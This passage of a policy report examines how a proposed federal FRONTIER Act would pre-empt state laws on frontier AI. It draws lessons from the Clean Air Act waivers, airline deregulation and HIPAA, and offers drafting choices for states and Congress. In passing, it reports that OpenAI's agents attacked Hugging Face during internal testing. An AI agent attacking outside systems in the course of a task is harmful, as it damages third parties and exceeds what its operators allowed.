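Bullock said that replacing state laws on auditing, transparency and incident reports with robust federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise". The July clause comes close to this. California's training data rule, for example, should now survive, because its purpose is unrelated to catastrophic risk. But the July bill gives more reason for his other worry, because its ban on state laws would no longer end after three years.

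State legislators also feared the uncertainty. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 of them, from 42 states, warned in a letter of 16 June that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the June clause in court. The July bill would still block the core of a frontier bill by one of them, Doug Fiefia of Utah, though it should spare the part about protecting children.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO also criticised the June draft's pre-emption. EPIC wants federal law to match the strongest state protections. The July bill roughly does that for incident reports, but it would stop states from setting a stronger standard that Congress could later match. A federal minimum that states could exceed would suit EPIC's position better.

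Hendrix reports that two trade groups for software and technology companies supported the June draft. The sponsors argue that developers should have a single national standard instead of fifty state ones, which is also the industry's case for pre-emption. The trade association CCIA makes that case more vocally than most, but it wasn't among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill. If the bill set only a minimum standard, such groups would have little reason to support it, since their members would take on the federal duties and could still face stricter state laws.

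Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they preferred federal rules, and in September OpenAI called for mandatory national ones. A company can sincerely want mandatory federal rules and still care a great deal about whether states may set stricter ones, so we can't tell from these statements which version the companies would support.

### A template and a bargaining chip

Supporters of state action hoped that Congress would copy laws that states had already passed, and they were right about the bill's content. Bullock found that parts of the June draft's transparency section came almost word for word from SB 53. The changes between June and July are stronger evidence, because the federal bill became stricter as stricter state laws appeared. The June draft had California's 15-day deadline. The July bill has the 72-hour deadline used by New York and Illinois, New York's ownership statement,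 and an audit with many of the conditions Illinois had just enacted, including one that lets the developer forbid the auditor to take notes.

No state had an emergency power or compulsory IVOs for the FRONTIER Act to copy. Virginia considered a licensing system for IVOs this year but enacted only a study of the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

It is harder to show that state laws made Congress more likely to act at all. Trahan cited Mythos as her reason, and the Hugging Face attack became public the same week the sponsors introduced the July bill. Still, state laws gave Obernolte's side something to gain from a deal. By 2026 three legislatures had passed frontier laws, the moratorium had failed, and he was co-writing a bill with audits. Without state laws or the threat of them, pre-emption would have been worth little to developers, and a Democrat would have had less to offer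 in exchange for the federal duties.

This counts somewhat against Mowshowitz's fear that a Californian law would take the pressure off Congress. But his warning about ending up with rules in the wrong place also applies to a federal law. The states' leverage is their power to pass new laws, and the July bill would have them give it up with no expiry date. If the federal rules then proved weak, or the Commerce Department didn't enforce them, states couldn't threaten new laws on disclosure, audits or incident reports to force an improvement. The June draft would have returned that power after three years.

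The evidence also has an obvious limit, which is that Congress hasn't passed anything. So far the template has improved a bill.

### Democratic majorities and the President's veto

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass Trahan's floor through the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate on most bills.

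President Trump could then veto it. In March he asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would keep states from regulating AI development, whereas a federal floor would let them keep regulating it. If everyone voted and Democrats stayed united, an override would need 31 Republicans in the House to reach 290 votes and 11 in the Senate to reach 67.

Republicans in Congress could conceivably vote to override a veto by a president of their own party. Many Republicans defended their states' powers in 2025, and in an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But voting for an override is harder than agreeing that a state should keep its laws.

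Trump might sign a ceiling, but Democrats now control which bills reach a vote, and many of them disliked even the temporary version. The leaders of House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Trahan conceded broad pre-emption when her party was in the minority, and has much less reason to do so now.

If Congress passes a law, it will therefore probably fall between her summary and the July bill. Congress could restore the three-year limit, start pre-emption only once the federal rules are working, or limit pre-emption to companies that the federal duties cover. Any of these changes would still leave Republicans with a national standard to point to.

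The states' position may also change while Congress negotiates. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues, and some of those states may pass frontier laws in 2027. Each law that differs from California's would make a national standard more valuable to developers and give them a reason to accept heavier federal duties in exchange for one.

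## How older federal laws share power with the states, and what drafters can take from them

Congress has decided many times whether states may go further than federal law. The Clean Air Act lets California write its own standards for new cars and lets other states copy them. The Airline Deregulation Act stops every state from regulating a few defined subjects. The health-privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) let any state set stricter ones.

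### Two rulebooks for cars

California limited car exhaust before Washington did. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when states such as New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits of their own, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*

In 1967 Congress pre-empted state emission standards for new vehicles, with an exception for any state that had adopted its own before 30 March 1966. Only California had. It needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can enforce a new standard. As Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) explains, the EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds one of three things:

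- California was arbitrary in deciding that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones
- the state doesn't need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions"
- they are inconsistent with the act's requirements for federal standards, which cover matters such as feasibility and lead time.

Other states can adopt California's standards without asking the EPA, but they must copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. By April 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had copied at least some of them. Together with California they accounted for about 40% of new car registrations.

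California kept its programme, and other states could choose either its rules or the federal ones but could not write their own. Carmakers were therefore guaranteed never to face more than two sets of rules. Many build all their cars to California's, according to Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable*.

Courts have enforced those limits. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that a Los Angeles-area agency couldn't escape pre-emption by regulating which vehicles fleet operators bought instead of what manufacturers built. In 1998 a federal appeals court struck down New York's sales quota for electric cars because California had dropped its own quota for the same years, which means a state that copies California's rules must also loosen them when California does.

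The same system would work badly for frontier AI. New York could keep its 72-hour reporting deadline, and Illinois its audits, only if California adopted them too. If California widened its definition of an incident in March 2027, a two-year notice period would stop New York from enforcing the new version until March 2029, and developers would have replaced their models several times by then. California's unusual smog also justified its special role, but a model that helps someone make a weapon is no more dangerous in Los Angeles than in Ohio.

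The 1966 cut-off date is more encouraging for anyone who wants states to pass light laws early, because Congress rewarded the state that already had a law. If a future Congress spares frontier laws that states passed before a certain date, the exemption would protect a modest law already in force but not a stronger bill still in committee.

### The dispute over the waivers

For decades the waivers caused little trouble. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 100 requests since 1967 and only one refusal, in 2008. The first Trump administration withdrew a waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022.

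In 2025 Republicans in Congress turned instead to the Congressional Review Act. It lets a simple majority in each chamber cancel a federal agency's rule if the President agrees. On 12 June Trump signed three resolutions revoking waivers, including the one for California's plan to phase out sales of new petrol cars by 2035, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attempts To Catch a "Waive* (2025) describes. California and ten other states sued.

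The dispute is about whether a waiver counts as a rule. The Congressional Review Act covers rules, and both the Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had said that a waiver is an order, meaning a decision on one applicant's request. Congress voted under the Act anyway. A year later the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, some dating back to 2009, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers To Congress* (2026). The EPA added two more in July.

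On 2 September a federal judge ordered the EPA to undo these reclassifications for now and criticised its "gamesmanship", as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026) reports. The administration has appealed, arguing that the judge intruded on Congress's authority (Goldberg (2026), *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). While the appeal was pending, the Senate voted 52–46 on 3 December to revoke California's rule on pollution from ships in port. The House had already voted to revoke it, and the decision now rests with Trump (LAist (2026), *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships*).

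A state that relies on federal permission can therefore lose it even after half a century. If Congress wanted to protect a state's frontier AI law, it would do better to write the exception into the statute. A later Congress could still repeal the exception, but would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

### A ceiling for airlines

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended most federal control of fares and routes, and barred states from replacing it with their own. States could no longer enforce laws "relating to rates, routes, or services" of airlines.

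By then, a federal board had set airline fares for forty years, but it had no power over airlines that flew only within a single state. In California and Texas, such airlines charged about half as much as federally regulated ones did for similar distances. The lower fares in these states helped persuade Congress to pass a law that reduced state powers.

The act let airlines set prices without asking fifty state regulators, but it left most other state aviation laws in place. Bullock's examples include airport zoning and the rules on driving an aeroplane along a public road.

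The Supreme Court read "relating to" broadly, as covering any state law with a connection to fares, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), it stopped states from using their general consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. Three years later, in *American Airlines v. Wolens*, it barred passengers from suing over broken frequent-flyer promises under Illinois's consumer fraud law but let them sue for breach of contract, because the airline had made those promises voluntarily.

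In 2007 New York passed a law requiring airlines to provide water, fresh air and working toilets to passengers stuck on the ground for more than three hours. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2008 because these were "services", which federal law bars states from regulating. The federal government did not issue its own rule on long delays until the end of 2009, so passengers went without the protection for well over a year.

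A clause this wide would threaten general state laws as well as SB 53. California's suit against OpenAI rests partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, and after *Morales* a state can't assume that such a law is safe. Congress also has nothing like the record on frontier AI that it had on airlines in 1978. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and no state has yet published a summary of the incidents reported to it.

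### A floor for medical privacy

HIPAA overrides a state privacy law only if the law conflicts with the federal rules and protects patients less. States could therefore keep stricter laws on subjects such as HIV tests and psychiatric records. Privacy rules for hospitals and insurers still vary by state, but the same statute gave them national formats for electronic claims, which states can't change without federal permission.

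Courts compare state privacy laws with HIPAA one provision at a time. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down a Florida law that made nursing homes give a dead resident's records to relatives, because it protected privacy less than HIPAA did. A year later Connecticut's highest court let a patient sue a clinic for negligence over a disclosure of medical records, and said HIPAA could help show what reasonable care required. A federal floor for frontier AI might similarly give courts a benchmark in negligence suits.

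HIPAA is a better model than the airline law for a fast-moving technology, because it lets states fill gaps without waiting for Congress. For example, HIPAA's privacy rules mostly don't cover health apps, but Washington state passed a law in 2023 that does.

But a floor would affect AI developers differently from hospitals. A hospital in Ohio mostly treats people in Ohio, so a stricter law in California hardly affects it. A strict Californian rule on training AI models would in practice apply to the whole country. This is the best argument against a floor, though it is much weaker when the state rule requires a report or a published document.

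The table applies each arrangement to a federal law that gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

| Model | California wants 24 hours | New York copies California | Texas wants 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Allowed with a waiver | Allowed after two years' notice | Blocked |
| Airline Deregulation Act | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| HIPAA | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

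### Did Congress always wait until it understood?

Bullock argues that past pre-emption was narrow because Congress knew what it was displacing. One of his examples is electricity, which reached American homes in the 1880s, when companies had to generate it within a few miles of their customers. Better technology later let them send it much further, and in 1935 Congress took over the regulation of wholesale trade between states and left local sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line sensibly in 1890, so Bullock thinks any attempt to divide authority over AI for the next ten years will fail. He suggests that pre-emption should last about two years at a time.

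Supporters of broad pre-emption can answer with the example of the internet. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as laws that brought uniformity to a young industry. The 1996 act included Section 230, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. Most Americans had never been online then, so Congress can't have known much about what it was displacing. American internet companies still went on to dominate the industry worldwide.

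Waiting also has drawbacks. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* blames exaggerated safety fears for the failure of two 2017 bills in Congress that would have set national rules for driverless cars. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who are more sceptical of pre-emption, find that Congress does best when it acts after state laws start to conflict but before they become entrenched. Bullock concedes that early state rules can become locked in, and that today's polarised Congress may struggle to pre-empt them piece by piece.

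The internet precedents are good evidence against the claim that Congress must always wait, but they do little to support the 2025 moratorium. Center for American Progress (2025) points out that the internet tax law covered one well-defined activity and had an expiry date. Section 230 was also limited to a particular kind of liability. The moratorium would have reached nearly every state law written specifically for AI. The precedents better support the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which names three functions.

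Older federal laws also show how hard early choices are to undo. Congress has made only one major change to Section 230 in thirty years, although leaders of both parties have called for more. Congress first passed the ban on internet taxes as a three-year moratorium and later made it permanent, as The Washington Times (2024) noted with approval. States should consider that three years of pre-emption might also become permanent before they accept it.

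Congress can act quickly to override a state law it considers too strict. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food had been in force for less than a month in 2016 when President Obama signed a much weaker national law that overrode it. About half the states had similar proposals pending at the time. This gives safety advocates a reason to prefer a light state law, since a strict one might provoke a weak federal ceiling.

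### Choices for a state drafter

A high threshold exempts startups and universities, which means fewer opponents, but it also exempts dangerous models that are cheap to train. Letting an agency revise the threshold limits that problem but gives companies near the threshold less certainty.

If a state law applies to anyone who sells or offers a model in the state, developers can't escape it by moving, and judges can see why the state has an interest. But that rule alone leaves out models that a developer uses only internally or is still testing, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Applying the law to development within the state as well would cover some of those models, but it would also give developers a reason to do that work elsewhere.

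A state can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal or EU rule, as SB 53 does for federal incident reporting. This spares developers duplicate work but makes the state depend on another government. In 2012, for example, California agreed to treat cars that met federal greenhouse-gas standards as meeting its own. When the first Trump administration proposed weaker federal standards in 2018, California amended its rule to accept only the earlier ones. Drafters should therefore specify from the start the date of the version they accept. Another drawback of accepting EU compliance is that the EU regulator gets the full safety framework, while the public may see only a summary. The state could accept the EU's risk assessment and still require the developer to publish its framework.

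Uniform definitions let a developer use one process everywhere and weaken the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, but they also spread mistakes from one state to another. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly don't cover stolen model weights until somebody gets hurt, so three legislatures would have to fix the same gap. States could agree on who counts as a frontier developer, which matters most for compliance, and still differ on what developers must report.

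If a law's provisions are separable, the rest of the law survives when a court or Congress removes part of it, but what remains may be a worse law than the legislature would have passed. Suppose a state requires audits and in return protects audited developers from some negligence suits. If federal law pre-empted only the audit requirement, a developer might claim the protection without being audited. Drafters can prevent this by stating which provisions must lapse together.

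An expiry date forces legislators to look at the evidence and may win over some who doubt that anyone knows which precautions work. But developers can put off expensive changes in the hope that the law will lapse, and opponents only have to block a renewal. The law might also expire just before Congress decides which existing state laws to spare. Requiring a review and letting an agency update the definitions would get most of the benefit with less risk.

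### Choices for Congress

A federal drafter can make some provisions floors and others ceilings. Following HIPAA, Congress could require a single form and a single place to file incident reports, and let states set shorter deadlines or cover more incidents. Developers would save some paperwork but would still have to follow the strictest state, so they would probably concede less than they would for a full ceiling. A full ceiling would harm the public more if the federal rule were wrong, because only Congress or a federal agency could then correct it.

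Drafters must also choose how to describe what states may not do. The airline law's phrase "relating to" reached far beyond fares. At the other extreme, Bullock notes, the federal law on junk email overrides state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so courts look mainly at the text of the state law. That wording protects more state law but lets a careful state drafter evade the federal rule. Congress could avoid most surprises by matching the preemption clause to the federal duties, so that a federal incident rule displaces only state incident rules, though developers would still face differing state laws on other subjects. Congress could also tell judges how to settle doubtful cases. Anthropic has asked for "ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority", according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

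The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the Constitution doesn't let Congress simply order states not to legislate, and that a pre-emption clause must regulate private parties. The airline law passes this test because it in effect gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares. A moratorium that gave developers neither duties nor rights would be open to challenge.

Congress can let states enforce a rule that they can't change. It did so for nutrition labels, and Fu and Phillips-Robins report that this helped persuade the first Bush administration to support a national standard. State attorneys general have also been able to sue under HIPAA since 2009. With more enforcers, a law is less likely to go unenforced because one federal agency is uninterested. But fifty attorneys general may interpret the same words differently, and their lawsuits could recreate a patchwork of state rules. HIPAA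 reduces this risk by requiring states to notify the federal government, which can join the case, and by barring a state suit while a federal one over the same violation is pending.

The last choice is when pre-emption begins. HIPAA gave Congress three years to pass a detailed privacy law and required the health department to write rules if Congress didn't. Congress missed the deadline, and most hospitals and insurers didn't have to comply with the department's rules until April 2003. State privacy laws stayed in force in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act would instead displace state laws on the day it became law, before its own duties took effect.

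If state laws stay in force until the federal rules are ready, developers would have to prepare for the federal rules while still obeying the state ones, possibly for years if the agency was slow. But they would also have a reason to help the agency finish, whereas if pre-emption came first, a developer that dislikes regulation would gain from every month of delay. Congress could shorten the overlap by pre-empting state laws one duty at a time. State incident-reporting rules would lapse when the federal reporting channel opened, and state framework rules would lapse when developers had to publish frameworks under federal law.
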